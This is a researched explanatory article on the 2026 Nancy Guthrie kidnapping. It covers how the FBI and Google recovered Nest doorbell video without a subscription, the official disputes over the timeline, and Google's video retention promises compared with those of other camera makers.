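# The FBI's recovery of Nancy Guthrie's Google Nest video and the debate over Ring's Search Party

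## The kidnapping and the doorbell camera

Nancy Guthrie, an 84-year-old who lived alone in the foothills outside Tucson, Arizona, disappeared from her home in the early hours of 1 February 2026. Investigators soon said they believed someone had taken her against her will, and because one of her children presents NBC's *Today* show, much of the United States was following the case within days. On 10 February the FBI released photographs and two short videos from the Google Nest doorbell camera at her front door, in which a masked person tries to block the lens. The release was a surprise because Guthrie had no recording subscription, the paid plan that keeps a camera's video for weeks, and the Pima County sheriff, Chris Nanos, had said that investigators therefore could not recover any of the footage, as O'Neil and Seewer reported in *Masked gunman outside Nancy Guthrie’s home in images released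 by FBI* (2026). The FBI's director, Kash Patel, attributed the find to "residual data located in backend systems", meaning the company's own servers and storage, which customers cannot reach. The video has not solved the case. On 2 November investigators had still named no main suspect or person of interest, according to CP24's *Authorities rule out new ransom note as not credible* (2026).

### The night of 31 January

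Nanos set out the official timeline on 5 February. The Associated Press version, which the San Mateo Daily Journal printed, gives these times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Saturday, 5:32 p.m. | Guthrie takes an Uber to a family member's home for dinner |
| 9:48 p.m. | A family member drops her off at her own home; the garage door opens |
| 9:50 p.m. | The garage door closes |
| Sunday, 1:47 a.m. | The doorbell camera disconnects |
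| 2:12 a.m. | Camera software detects movement; no video is available |
| 2:28 a.m. | Guthrie's pacemaker app loses its connection to her phone |
| 11:56 a.m. | Her family checks on her after she misses church |
| 12:03 p.m. | The family calls 911 |
| 12:15 p.m. | Investigators arrive and begin a search |

The 2:28 entry is probably the best guide to when Guthrie left. Her phone does not appear to have moved, as Fry and Winton noted in *Nancy Guthrie Kidnapping* (2026), so its lost connection to her pacemaker may mean that Guthrie had moved out of range. Wireless connections also drop for more ordinary reasons, and the timeline cannot rule those out.

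The two camera entries are harder to interpret. Riddle and Liedtke (2026) reported in *Law enforcement thought Nancy Guthrie’s smart camera was disconnected* that neither local nor federal officers answered questions about what "disconnected" meant. Nanos confirmed that someone had removed the doorbell camera but would not say that anyone had smashed cameras around the house, according to the website of the television station KRDO. A photograph in Fox News' *SEE THE PHOTOS* shows the bare mounting plate beside the front door. Nanos told reporters that the sheriff's department did not have the doorbell camera, according to the local site This Is Tucson. Without it, investigators could not look for video in the camera's own memory.

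Nanos first said that the software had detected a person at 2:12, and later that the movement could have been an animal. The doorbell camera had gone offline 25 minutes earlier, so it is unclear how it could have detected anything, or whether the detection came from a different camera. The official accounts conflict on this.

### What the clips show

Fry and Winton date the images to 1:47 a.m., the same minute the camera disconnected, according to the timeline. If that is right, the camera recorded the person who was disabling it.

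The two videos together last less than a minute, according to *FBI, sheriff detain person for questioning in Nancy Guthrie kidnapping* (O'Neil, Seewer and Golden, 2026). In one, a person wearing a ski mask, gloves, long sleeves and a backpack walks up to the door, notices the camera and puts a hand over the lens. The person then looks around the patio and yard for something to cover it with, pulls up part of a plant and holds it in front of the camera. At some point the person has a flashlight in their mouth. In the other video, the person approaches the front archway with their head tilted down, away from the camera.

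Patel called the person "armed". Fry and Winton describe a holstered gun, easily visible at the front of the waist, but O'Neil and colleagues thought it was not entirely clear that the holster held a gun. The pictures clearly show the holster and gloves. According to a later report in the San Mateo Daily Journal, the gloves looked thicker than most and shimmered in the light.

On 12 February the FBI described the suspect as a man of average build, 5 feet 9 or 5 feet 10 inches tall, with a black 25-litre Ozark Trail Hiker Pack. The Arizona Daily Star reported that the description came from a forensic analysis of the doorbell footage. The clips match what was on the porch, where Fox News photographed the remains of the flowers near drops of blood. DNA tests had already shown that blood on the porch was Guthrie's. The clips do not show Guthrie, how she left the house, or whether she was alive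 when she did.

### How a cloud doorbell camera works

A cloud doorbell camera captures video at the front door and sends it over the home's Wi-Fi to the company's data centres (the "cloud"), which store most of the footage. The details below apply to Google's Nest range and vary between models.

Google's guide to the sensors in its home devices lists a camera and a microphone for all its Nest doorbells. The battery-powered model also has a motion sensor that wakes the device and a magnetic sensor that can detect tampering.

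Software then decides whether anything worth recording has happened. Google's *Learn how Nest cameras detect sound and motion* explains that it searches the picture for people, animals and moving vehicles. Another setting makes it react to any change in the usual background, so a gently moving branch may set off an alert. On newer models this analysis runs mostly inside the camera. On older ones, the more advanced detection that subscribers pay for runs on Google's servers. Neither method is fully reliable. Google's *Camera and doorbell alerts* warns that the software can mistake a person crawling on the ground for a pet, or react to a picture of a dog on a T-shirt. Without pictures, a detection is weak evidence of what was there, so Nanos's change from a person to a possible animal is less odd than it sounds.

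By default, when the software detects something, the camera makes a short recording called an event clip. Some models can instead record around the clock with the right subscription.

The clip then goes to the cloud. According to Riddle and Liedtke, common doorbell cameras lack the memory cards needed to store large amounts of video, so the footage routinely travels to data centres in the United States and other countries. According to Google's *Learn how Nest cameras store recorded video*, newer models that lose their connection but still have power can hold up to an hour of events in internal memory, which the owner cannot open. They upload those events when they reconnect, then erase the local copy. A camera without power records nothing, and the second-generation wired doorbell stops recording in a power cut because its battery is too weak to run it.

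Meanwhile, the owner's phone gets a notification when the camera detects a person, an animal, a vehicle or some other motion. The owner can watch live video in the app or review saved events, either on a timeline or in a list that gives each event's type, time and duration. Google's instructions for the app also explain how to download a clip, which the owner can keep even if the cloud copy is later deleted.

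That later part is expiry. Google deletes each recording from the video history once it reaches a certain age, which depends on the camera and the plan. Without a subscription, the limit is six hours at most under the terms in Google's *Learn about event and 24/7 video history*. Guthrie's family called 911 more than ten hours after her camera disconnected, so under those terms a clip from 1:47 a.m. would already have gone from the app. Recovering the video depended on how long a copy could stay on Google's servers after that.

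### What a subscription adds, and what removing the camera leaves behind

Google's recording subscription, Google Home Premium (formerly Nest Aware), mainly extends how long footage is kept. The Standard plan keeps event clips for up to 30 days. The Advanced plan keeps them for up to 60 days and adds up to 10 days of continuous recording on wired cameras that support it. A customer who switches from Advanced to Standard loses event clips older than 30 days. Subscribers also get better detection and, on some cameras, recognition of familiar faces. Camera owners can watch live video without a subscription.

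With the Standard plan, if the clip had uploaded normally, someone with access to Guthrie's account could have found it in the app that Sunday afternoon or at any time in the next month. The FBI released its version nine days after the disappearance.

Google's *What to do if your Nest cam or doorbell is stolen* says that uploaded footage remains in the cloud after a theft, and that a thief without the account password can neither view it nor tamper with it. It also asks subscribers to save any clips of the theft for the police. Any footage the camera had not yet uploaded would leave with the device.

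Jim Jones, who directs the digital forensics program at George Mason University, said in Michigan Public's *How the FBI might have gotten inaccessible camera footage* (2026) that cutting the power only stops the recording. Whatever the camera has already captured is then "a little bit safer", because no newer recording will overwrite it. He also thought that video from Guthrie's camera had probably gone to the cloud even without a subscription, though Google would have had no obligation to keep it. Jones was reasoning from how such systems generally work and had no inside knowledge of this one, but his account fits what the FBI found. Whoever took the camera ended the recording and removed the hardware, but footage of the approach to the door was still on a server.

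### From 1 to 12 February

The FBI released the video during an argument about a different company's cameras. Ring, the doorbell maker that Amazon owns, had run a 30-second Super Bowl commercial for Search Party, a feature that uses AI to look for a lost dog in recordings from nearby outdoor cameras. 404 Media's *With Ring, American Consumers Built a Surveillance Dragnet* describes Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, explaining in the commercial that posting one photo of the dog starts the search, and a box forming on screen around a missing dog called Milo. Many viewers wondered whether the same system could track people, and some said they would turn the feature off.

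Ring was also planning to work with Flock Safety, which sells number-plate readers and camera networks to police. In October 2025, the companies announced that they would connect Flock's systems to Community Requests, the Ring feature police use to publicly ask camera owners in an area for video. They cancelled the plan four days after the Super Bowl. Ring (2026) said the work would have taken far more time and resources than expected, and Flock Safety's *Flock and Ring Cancel Announced Community Requests Integration* (2026) presented the decision as best for both companies' customers. Both companies said the connection had never launched and Flock had received no video from Ring customers. Search Party did not involve Flock, and Ring did not give the advertisement as a reason for the cancellation, according to Fortune's *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm*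 (2026), though the timing invited people to connect the cancellation with the advertisement.

Guthrie's doorbell was a Google product, so her case and Ring's troubles had no camera, company or feature in common. They did share a fortnight:

- **1 February:** Guthrie's family reports her missing. The sheriff's department announces her disappearance that evening.
- **2 February:** The authorities say they believe that someone took her against her will.
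- **4 February:** Investigators return to her house, which they had handed back to the family earlier in the week.
- **5 February:** Nanos presents the timeline and says that there is no video of the 2:12 a.m. detection because Guthrie had no subscription. Officials report that blood on the porch is hers, and the FBI offers a reward of $50,000.
- **8 February:** Ring's advertisement runs during the Super Bowl on NBC, in a slot that Ads of Brands' *Miniac Partners With Ring on Super Bowl Ad* places in the third quarter.
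- **10 February:** The FBI releases the doorbell images and videos.
- **11 February:** The sheriff's department has now received nearly 18,000 calls since the disappearance, more than 4,000 of them in the previous 24 hours, according to Michigan Public's *Investigators release a flurry of leads in the search for Nancy Guthrie* (2026).
- **12 February:** The FBI publishes its description of the man in the video and doubles the reward. On the same day Ring and Flock cancel their plan.

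## What investigators said about how the video was recovered

Most of what the public knows about the recovery comes from Nanos, Patel and a few people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Nanos and Patel later fell out over the case, so their statements from early February are generally better evidence than those they made after each had a position to defend.

### From "no video available" to the release

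Nanos discussed the cameras on Monday 2 February, the day after Guthrie's family reported her missing. According to the interview transcript in GoTranscript's *Sheriff*, he said his priority was the cameras at her home and that investigators needed help downloading the footage. He described the cameras as "not cloud based" but thought the footage might be "on a server somewhere". Those remarks are hard to reconcile, and he was probably still learning what kind of cameras they were. He also said the FBI, Google and Apple had been offering help.

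At a briefing the next day, Nanos said the department had submitted its evidence, including camera images, to laboratories and technology companies. The department did not have the footage yet. When a reporter asked what the bottleneck was, he said he had been asking the same thing and that it was "a process", according to the transcript in Rev's *Nancy Guthrie Update*.

Nanos made his best-known statement on 5 February, when he took reporters through the timeline. He said software had detected a person at 2:12 a.m., "but there is no video available". The Western Journal's *Sheriff Reveals New Details Surrounding Nancy Guthrie's Disappearance* also quotes his explanation that, without a subscription, the recording would "rewrite itself", meaning that new data would replace the old. But he added that this was what his analysis teams had told him, and said "We're not done with that", according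 to an NPR story carried by the public broadcaster KPBS. He had not ruled out a recovery, though he gave no sign of expecting one.

Five days later Patel posted the images on X. His post began "Over the last eight days", according to Tom's Guide, and described the FBI and the sheriff's department working with "private sector partners" on footage that might be "lost, corrupted, or inaccessible". He gave the removal of recording devices as one possible cause. The full passage, which TechRadar quotes, ends with the phrase "residual data located in backend systems" without explaining it.

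The same day, CNN reported in Gold and Stelter's *How Google played a key role in recovering the video* that Google's engineers had recovered the data after several days, citing one unnamed person familiar with the investigation. The work was so complex that investigators did not know whether it would succeed. The same person said that investigators had sent Google a search warrant the previous week, but according to Mediaite's *Nancy Guthrie Suspect Video Obtained With Help From Google*, it was unclear whether a warrant had been used.

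In Grabien's *John Miller Praises Google Engineers for Finding Guthrie Footage*, the television analyst said that footage from every Nest camera in America goes "into the same bin", and that the engineers had to find Guthrie's at the bottom of a pile that Google's systems were about to erase. He thought they might have retrieved it from her account on the first day if she had had a recording subscription. It is unclear how much of this Miller had heard from people involved and how much was his own explanation.

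Google said very little. It did not immediately answer when Riddle and Liedtke asked how an apparently disconnected camera had captured the masked person and how the footage was extracted. They also asked law enforcement who was working on the recovery, but got no answer.

Early on, Joseph Giacalone, a retired New York police sergeant, told Riddle and Liedtke that agents had probably held the video back for a couple of days while they quietly tried to identify the man. But an FBI official said on X that the bureau had released the images within hours of obtaining them, according to Gold and Stelter. The official's statement is the better evidence, since Giacalone was reasoning from experience of other cases. It also fits CNN's account of a recovery that took days.

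Nanos told Reuters on 13 February that the video was the strongest evidence in the case. According to the version of the interview in Malay Mail (2026), the footage took days to "retrieve and reassemble" from deleted data, apparently left unarchived on Google's servers. "Reassemble" suggests that engineers found pieces of video rather than a finished clip, but Reuters was paraphrasing, so the word may be the reporter's.

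Phillips (2026) reports in *Sheriff* that Nanos told NewsNation his office was working with Google to get more footage from the house. CBS News reported in *Accomplice not ruled out in Nancy Guthrie disappearance, Arizona sheriff says* that, in the week after the doorbell video's release, the sheriff's department said Google had still recovered no other footage and that engineers were working on other cameras from the property.

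### Patel's later account

On 5 May Patel gave a longer version on Sean Hannity's podcast. He said that after the FBI joined the investigation, it asked whether anyone was talking to Google, and that he then called Google's leadership himself to ask if they could "go into the cache" and look for data before it was deleted. FOX6's *Nancy Guthrie* quotes the exchange. A cache is temporary storage, so the term is compatible with "backend systems" and somewhat more specific.

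He returned to the idea in an interview with Fox News Digital on 23 July. He said Google had not kept the recording because Guthrie had not paid for it, but there was a chance it was in the cache "just before it was being deleted". FOX 10 Phoenix's *Nancy Guthrie video may have been erased after FBI kept out* includes the interview.

Accounts differ on whether Google's systems had already deleted the video or were about to. Reuters wrote of deleted data, while Patel and Miller described data awaiting deletion. This may be only a difference in wording, because a company can mark a file as deleted some time before it erases the contents. Still, the discrepancy is a reason not to rely much on the word "cache". Patel was speaking informally, months after the event, and on the podcast he called the camera a "Ring doorbell" and said that agents "went in and got" it, although it was a Google Nest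 and was missing from the house. By then he was also arguing that the sheriff had made the FBI lose valuable time, and a video rescued at the last moment supports that argument.

### Eight days of work, or four days of waiting

Eight days before 10 February is 2 February, but Patel told Hannity that "for four days, we were kept out of the investigation", which would put the FBI's arrival at about 5 February. He repeated the claim in June, telling NewsNation that the FBI had offered help immediately and was "not let in for four days", according to The News International's *Nancy Guthrie abduction* (2026).

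Nanos responded to the podcast in a written statement. He said that he went to the scene on the first night, that a member of an FBI task force was there working with his staff, and that both his department and the Guthrie family had promptly notified the FBI. Casiano (2026), in *Nancy Guthrie case sparks clash as FBI Director Kash Patel rips sheriff*, quotes him as saying that Patel "was not on scene" but that coordination with the bureau "began without delay". Nanos rejected Patel's claims again at the end of July, when the headline of Hindustan Times' *Nancy Guthrie update* (2026) quoted him as saying "They were there". The headline of IBTimes UK's *'Misinformed'* (2026) quoted the word "misinformed" from the same round of the dispute.

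The best evidence against a literal reading of Patel's claim comes from the FBI. Jon Edwards, the assistant special agent in charge of its Tucson office, stood beside Nanos at the briefing on 3 February and said the bureau was already downloading and analysing mobile phones, obtaining cell tower information and conducting interviews. Patel's post a week later counted eight days of work with private companies. That count could fit his four-day claim if the sheriff's department, which the post also named, did the first part of that work alone, but this would not explain the FBI work Edwards described.

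Nanos's reply also has weaknesses. FOX 10 Phoenix points out that the task force member at the scene was not a federal agent. In February, Nanos told Fox News that he had contacted the FBI on "the next working day" after Guthrie went missing. She disappeared on a Sunday, so that was Monday. That is prompt by most standards, but Nanos himself had said that 24 hours without her medicine could be fatal.

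Edwards's and Patel's accounts may be largely compatible. Edwards called the bureau's role mainly "analytical and technical support" for the sheriff, whereas Patel said in July that he had wanted to send scores of people from the outset. On the evening of 4 February, President Trump announced that he had directed federal law enforcement to put itself at the family's complete disposal, and the next day the head of the FBI's Phoenix office, Heith Janke, spoke at a press conference on the case, according to Michigan Public's *Day 5 of search for Nancy Guthrie* (2026). Both accounts would fit this timeline if the FBI had a small role from Monday and a much larger one from Thursday. In that case, "kept out" would be an exaggeration, though Patel would still have had some grounds for complaint.

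Patel also objected that Nanos had sent DNA samples to a private laboratory in Florida instead of the FBI's own in Quantico, Virginia, which Patel said would have analysed them within days. Nanos had already told Reuters that he and local FBI leaders chose the Florida laboratory together. If so, the FBI's local office helped make a major decision about the evidence, which again suggests that it was not excluded.

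It is unclear when somebody first asked Google to look for the video. According to Patel, the FBI had to raise the idea. But on 2 February Nanos had already named Google among the companies offering help, and the next day he said that his department was working with the companies that owned or built the cameras. CNN's source dated the warrant only to "last week". Google therefore probably knew before 5 February that investigators wanted the footage, but these statements don't establish whether anyone had asked its engineers by then to search beyond the customer's account. A call from the FBI's director may well have given the request higher priority.

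### Which camera, and at what time

The FBI said only that the clips were from "the morning of her disappearance". Fry and Winton put them at 1:47 a.m. That time fits the footage, because the person notices a working camera and looks for something to cover it with, which makes most sense just before the camera went offline.

If the clips were recorded at 1:47, Nanos's statement of 5 February was more accurate than it now looks. He said that there was no video of the 2:12 detection, and the release did not contradict that. It did undermine his explanation, because footage from the same night had survived without a subscription. If the clips instead show the person the software detected at 2:12, Nanos was also wrong about the video, and the doorbell was still recording 25 minutes after it had "disconnected".

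Tom's Guide suggested how that could happen. It identified the doorbell as a battery-powered model that could keep recording to its own memory after losing Wi-Fi. But whoever took the doorbell also took its memory, and Patel said the data came from backend systems. The memory could explain the recovery only if the camera reconnected and uploaded the recording at some point, and no official has described that.

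A simpler possibility is that the 2:12 detection came from a different camera. News organisations disagree about this. Riddle and Liedtke wrote as though the doorbell had made the detection, and the NPR story that KPBS carried also attributes it to the doorbell. The timeline that Fox News published in February lists a doorbell camera at 1:47 and a "security camera" at 2:12, and its later article, *FBI-released Nancy Guthrie doorbell photo captured on separate date*, attributes the detection to "one of her cameras". Nanos said that software detected a person "on camera", which fits either version.

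Tom's Guide assumed that Guthrie had only one camera, but the sheriff's department has said there were others. If a second camera detected the person, that would explain how someone was detected while the doorbell was disconnected. It would also mean that another recording might once have existed, showing a person at the house shortly before Guthrie's pacemaker app lost contact with her phone. So far, the only evidence for this is Fox's wording.

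### The picture from an earlier day

On 10 February the FBI presented its images as a set, showing an armed person who appeared to have tampered with the camera on the morning Guthrie disappeared. In one still, unlike the others, the masked person has no backpack or visible holster.

On 23 February, ABC News reported that this still came from an earlier day (Katersky, Margolin and Ault, 2026, *Suspect in Nancy Guthrie abduction appeared to visit her house before*). Its sources, described only as familiar with the investigation, theorized that the man came to the door, noticed the camera, was scared off and later returned. A source confirmed to Fox News the same day that the still was from an earlier day but would not give the date, citing the active investigation. By July, Fox News Digital dated the visit to about three weeks before the kidnapping.

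The FBI and the sheriff's department both declined to comment to ABC. At different times, investigators asked neighbours to check their cameras for the whole of January, for the night of 11 January, and for the hours around the disappearance. The night of 11 January is exactly three weeks before 1 February. Investigators could have had another reason to ask about that night, but the match gives the anonymous reports some indirect support. Two news organisations reported the same thing, but this adds less support than it seems to because they may have spoken to the same person.

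Fox News noted that differences in the clothing had led experts to doubt that the still shows the same man. Jason Pack, a former FBI agent, told ABC that if it was the same person, he might have been watching the house and planning.

The earlier date also complicates the account of the recovery. As Fox News observed, the FBI and Google must have recovered more than the last event the camera recorded. In July, Patel said the video was caught "just before it was being deleted", which suggests that the data was kept only briefly. If the date is right, that cannot fully explain how a picture three weeks old was recovered. Google's systems may have kept different pieces of data for different lengths of time, or the still may have survived in a different place from the clips.

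### Would an earlier start have saved more?

Patel argued in July that if the FBI had joined the investigation sooner, agents might have recovered more footage of the intruder, pictures from an earlier visit or even a suspect's vehicle. In the same article, Morgan Wright, who runs the National Center for Open and Unsolved Cases, said that if engineers found this video in a cache when it was almost gone, "that implies that another video was deleted". He thought that waiting four days "may have been fatal" to some of the footage.

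This is an inference, and nobody has produced evidence of a lost recording. Wright is surely right that an earlier search has a better chance, because temporary data tends to disappear. But the four-day delay deprived investigators of a useful video only if the camera had recorded something else worth having, and that recording still existed on 1 February but vanished before the search began. The FBI must also have been able to start the search sooner if Nanos had fully welcomed it on the first day.

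The first condition is plausible. The experts whom Fox News Digital consulted thought that a video of the earlier visit had probably existed, since cameras of this kind record clips and only a still is public. But that video would have been about three weeks old when Guthrie disappeared, so Google's systems may well have erased it before anyone had a reason to look. If a still that old could survive into February, age alone did not determine what survived. The third condition is doubtful because, as noted above, the FBI was already giving technical support by 3 February and Nanos said that his department was already dealing with the camera companies. FOX 10 Phoenix concedes that it is unknown whether any footage was lost or how useful it would have been.

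### What is missing from the public record

No technical report on the recovery appears to be public, nor does the warrant that CNN's source described or any court filing that explains the work. Such documents often become public in criminal cases because prosecutors have to show where a video came from. But no suspect has been named, so there has been no trial at which a Google engineer might testify.

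Even without those records, the officials' statements are good evidence that Google's systems held video from Guthrie's doorbell although she had no subscription, and that specialists needed several days to recover it. Patel stated the first point on the record, and the released clips support it. CNN's source and Reuters both support the second. The statements are much weaker evidence of how the system worked, because neither Patel nor Nanos did the engineering and none of these accounts comes from a named person who did. "Residual data" could mean a file queued for deletion, a leftover working copy or fragments on a disk, and each would have different consequences for other Nest owners.

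Ordinary records would settle several of the disputes. A dated warrant would show when investigators formally asked Google for the footage. Google's record of when its servers received each image could show whether 1:47 or 2:12 is correct, and could date the still without the backpack. A log of where the engineers found the files would show whether Patel's "cache" was a technical description or a figure of speech.

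## What Google promised about footage from cameras without a subscription

Google tells owners that a camera without a subscription saves three or six hours of activity, depending on the model, and that Google deletes the recordings after they expire. It publishes no figure for how long a copy of an expired clip can stay on its servers, but its general data deletion policy allows about two months for deletion and up to six months for backups. If that policy covers expired clips, it is not surprising that Guthrie's video still existed nine days later. However, Google also tells camera owners that deleted video cannot be recovered, and it does not explain how that is consistent with the policy.

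### What owners get free and what they pay for

Nest owners without a subscription still get some history. According to Google's guide to video history, the newest doorbell, the third-generation wired model, offers up to six hours of event clips of up to ten seconds each. The battery doorbell and the second-generation wired model offer up to three hours. The oldest wired doorbell offers no video history without a subscription, only photo snapshots from the past three hours. Clips on older cameras can be up to five minutes long, according to Google's *Delete video history and snapshots*, so some owners of older doorbells get fewer hours of history but much longer clips.

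These limits are easy to misread. Google's guide lists a subscription as a requirement for event history and exempts only the battery camera and battery doorbell, but its table also gives free history to several wired models. Google's deletion page first tells all non-subscribers that their camera saves up to six hours, then mentions the three-hour limit for older models. Android Central's *Amazon's Ring and Google's Nest are in the news* (2026) said the battery doorbell saves six hours, probably because of that first statement. Android Authority's *Nest Cam footage recovered in kidnap case sparks privacy fears* (2026) first said that event recording requires a subscription, so Guthrie's footage should not have existed, and then that non-subscribers get three hours of event recording.

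The Standard plan costs $10 a month or $100 a year, and the Advanced plan $20 a month or $200 a year. Google deletes a subscriber's video before the plan's 30 or 60 days are up if the customer removes every camera from the account. Pulling a doorbell off the wall does not remove it from the account. Google also deletes video early "at the end of your billing period", which presumably means the last period after a cancellation.

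### Which doorbell Guthrie had

No official appears to have publicly named the model of Guthrie's camera. Tom's Guide's *How did the FBI get Nancy Guthrie's Google Nest camera footage* identifies it as a wireless "Nest Doorbell (2nd Gen)", but the doorbell Google labels "2nd gen" is wired, and its wireless one is called the Nest Doorbell (battery). Android Central describes Guthrie's as a battery doorbell. Tom's Guide attributes its identification only to "the investigation", and Android Central gives no source, so the battery model is just the best guess.

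If it is right, the three-hour limit applied. The same limit would have applied to the second-generation wired doorbell, so confusing the two models would not change the outcome. A clip from 1:47 a.m. would have expired at about 4:47, seven hours before Guthrie's family came to check on her.

One of the released videos weakly suggests that the camera was one of the three-hour models rather than the newest one, which offers ten-second previews. In the video, the person tries to cover the lens with a hand and then fetches part of a plant to block it, which is a lot to do in ten seconds. But the FBI may have joined several clips together, and Google's servers may have held more than the app would have shown.

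The doorbell model matters more for judging Google than for working out what the family could have seen. If Guthrie had a battery doorbell, which saves video for non-subscribers, the only question is why the video lasted so long. If she had the oldest wired doorbell, which gives non-subscribers only snapshots, Google's servers held video that her free service did not include.

### When a clip leaves the app, and when no copy is left

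People arguing about the case often treated deletion as a single event. In practice the owner stops seeing a clip, the company starts deleting it, and at some later point no copy remains. Google puts clear numbers on only some of this:

| | Free event clips | Subscribers' event clips | Data a user deletes from a Google Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Owner stops seeing it** | After 3 or 6 hours | After 30 or 60 days | Immediately, if all goes to plan |
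| **Google starts deleting it** | Apparently at expiry | Apparently at expiry | Immediately |
| **No copy remains** | No figure | No figure for expired clips | After about 2 months, or up to 6 months in backups |

The word "apparently" is there because Google says that video history and snapshots "expire and are automatically deleted" but doesn't say how soon deletion follows expiry. Google is more explicit about Gemini for Home, its AI home assistant. *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity* says that Google starts removing activity from its systems as soon as the user or an automatic timer deletes it. That page concerns records of activity with the assistant, so it is only a hint about how Google treats camera clips.

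The figures in the right-hand column come from Google's general retention policy. When someone deletes data from a Google Account, Google aims to hide it immediately and then clears it from storage, which generally takes around two months. This often includes a recovery period of up to a month, in case the user deleted something by mistake. Encrypted backups can hold data for up to six months. Google warns that maintenance, outages and bugs can delay deletion, and it may keep some data longer for legal reasons, such as a subpoena.

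Guthrie's footage fits this timetable. If the clip from 1:47 a.m. expired three hours later, Google would finish clearing it from its main storage around the start of April, and a backup could last until about the start of August. The still without the backpack also fits. If it dates from 11 January, it was about a month old when the FBI published it.

But Google probably didn't write the policy with these clips in mind. The policy describes the two-month process for data that a user deletes. For data that expires on a schedule, it says only that Google sets a period for each type. It doesn't mention home video, and its examples are things like the width and height of a browser window, which Google may keep for nine months.

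TechRadar's *How did authorities retrieve seemingly 'inaccessible' video doorbell cam footage* takes this objection further. Its writer, Lance Ulanoff, argues that the deletion process assumes a paying customer, because anyone without a subscription is telling Google not to store their video at all. This reads too much into declining to pay, since Google openly offers non-subscribers a few hours of saved video, and owners of several models who want none can choose "No video history" in the settings. Ulanoff is more convincing when he doubts that the policy covers automatic expiry. Google says the recovery period protects people from accidental loss, a reason that hardly applies when nobody pressed "delete".

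Nest, which Google has owned since 2014, has its own, vaguer privacy documents. In its retention statement, Nest says its systems are designed to delete subscribers' video "within a few days" after a customer deletes their Nest account, and most other account data within a few months, though some data may persist for longer. This timeline does not apply to Guthrie's clips, because she was not a subscriber and there is no sign that anyone deleted her account. Nest's *Frequently asked questions about privacy* warns that backup copies "may linger for some time" after deletion and that the company may keep certain data longer if the law requires it.

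These documents concern Nest accounts, so they may not have covered Guthrie. Google's table shows the battery doorbell's video history in the Google Home app but not in the old Nest app. If she had that model, she probably used a Google Account, but investigators have not said whether she did.

Google's page about deleting camera history contains the statement that fits the recovery least well. Google says that once an owner has deleted video history and snapshots, "they can't be recovered. We don't keep backups." It gives the warning about backups in the instructions for manual deletion, but it also says in the page's introduction that deleted history can't be recovered, without limiting this to manual deletion.

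An ordinary owner would surely take this sentence to mean that the video no longer exists, but some of Guthrie's video did still exist. Google may mean that it keeps nothing it could use to restore a customer's history if they changed their mind, which would make the sentence true. Guthrie's family could not have got the clips back through the app, even though Google's engineers could recover them.

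Android Authority pointed out that Google's limits apply to the history users can see, and that Google does not promise in its terms to keep non-subscribers' recordings for only three hours. This is correct about the last remaining copy of a recording, but it is a little generous to Google, which tells owners that it deletes expired clips without mentioning there that copies they can't see may be kept longer.

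The general policy may not be the whole explanation. If the clips had been in an ordinary month-long recovery period, Google should have been able to restore them fairly easily, but CNN's source described a slow and uncertain job. Either Google's recovery period does not cover expired camera clips, or something else made them hard to find or read.

### Whether the owner can tell that a camera is sending video

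After the video's release, Riddle and Liedtke pointed to a line in Google's privacy policy warning that "you may not see a visual indicator" while a camera is sending footage to Google's servers. They took this to mean that a camera can record while offline, which is consistent with the delayed uploads of newer Nest cameras.

The warning seems to conflict with Google's promise, in its guide to privacy in the home, of "a clear visual indicator such as a green light" when a camera is on and sending video. The sentence that Riddle and Liedtke quote begins with "That means", so it depends on a condition in the previous sentence, and their article leaves that sentence out. The condition may be a delayed upload, in which case the light would be on when the camera was recording but not when the footage left the house.

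The warning covers how video gets to Google, not how long Google keeps it, so it is less relevant to Guthrie's case than another commitment in the same guide. Google promises there that customers can access, review and delete video at any time if they stored it through a subscription. Non-subscribers can delete the history they can still see, but Google describes no way for them to check whether an expired clip is still on its servers or to speed up its removal.

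### Whether Google trains AI on the footage

Google's public statements mostly count against the suspicion, raised by some commentators, that it keeps footage from cameras without a subscription because the footage is useful for training AI. But none of the statements specifically covers expired clips.

In August 2024, a spokesperson said that Google would not train its Gemini models on consumers' videos "except where users have explicitly consented to their videos being used", according to Tom's Guide's *Google is using AI*. The company's current wording is looser. Google says in *Get started with Gemini for Home features* that it does not use customers' personal data to train generative AI models "outside of Google Home", which seems to leave room for training models that work inside Google Home. The statement also covers only generative AI, which produces text or pictures, and the software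 that spots a person on a porch may not be generative.

Google uses Gemini to describe camera events in writing and to search them. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, these features require the Advanced plan, and the customer has to accept a set of disclosures before turning them on. Guthrie had no plan, so these features do not explain why her video was on the servers. Advertising does not explain it either, if Google keeps its promise not to use home video to personalise ads.

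The suspicion that Google kept the clips for training has little support. Google's wording does not rule out every kind of training, but slow deletion is a simpler explanation for why the clips still existed after nine days.

### What other makers keep

Siminoff, Ring's founder, told Fox News that Ring keeps nothing if a customer has no subscription or deletes a recording, and that he knew this because he had built the systems with his team, according to TechRadar. Other makers avoid the problem by keeping recordings in the home. Mozilla Foundation's *Eufy Security Cams* explains that Eufy stores footage locally and offers optional cloud storage. Tom's Guide notes that owners need a storage device such as the company's HomeBase 3. Lorex says that recordings stay on the customer's device and that it can see them only if the customer asks for help with a fault.

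| Maker | What it keeps without a subscription | Where | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Nest | 3 or 6 hours of event clips, or snapshots only on the oldest models | Google's servers | Google |
| Ring | No recordings | Not applicable | Siminoff, in TechRadar |
| Eufy | Recordings | The owner's storage device, with the cloud optional | Mozilla Foundation |
| Lorex | Recordings | The owner's device | Lorex |

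Siminoff may well be right about Ring, but a company's general statement about deletion is weak evidence that no copy survives. His assurance resembles the one on Google's deletion page, and before February, a Nest owner who read that page would have had little reason to expect that the FBI could obtain a nine-day-old clip. Siminoff was also speaking for a competitor on a subject that was awkward for Google.

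Local storage is easier to trust on this point because the company never has the recordings. Its drawback is that an intruder can take the equipment, as happened with Guthrie's doorbell. Investigators might have had the footage on the first afternoon if it had been stored in a separate box inside the house and the kidnapper had not found it.

### What Google has said and changed since February

Google does not appear to have rewritten its promises. TechRadar quoted the passage on free clips in February, soon after the FBI's release, and the May and July 2026 versions of Google's *Delete video history and snapshots* have the same wording. Both versions also say that Google keeps no backups, so Google was still making that assurance five months after the recovery. The two-month and six-month figures in the general policy were already in Google's *Privacy & Terms* in November 2025. The prices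 of both plans were also the same in December 2025 and April 2026.

*Google explains why your Nest camera is missing some features* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google will retire the Nest app on 25 January 2027 and move supported devices to Google Home. Until an owner transfers a camera, Google Home shows its live picture but no event history. Owners could easily conclude that Google has deleted the history, when they are only looking in the wrong app. Google has not presented the move as a change to how long it keeps video.

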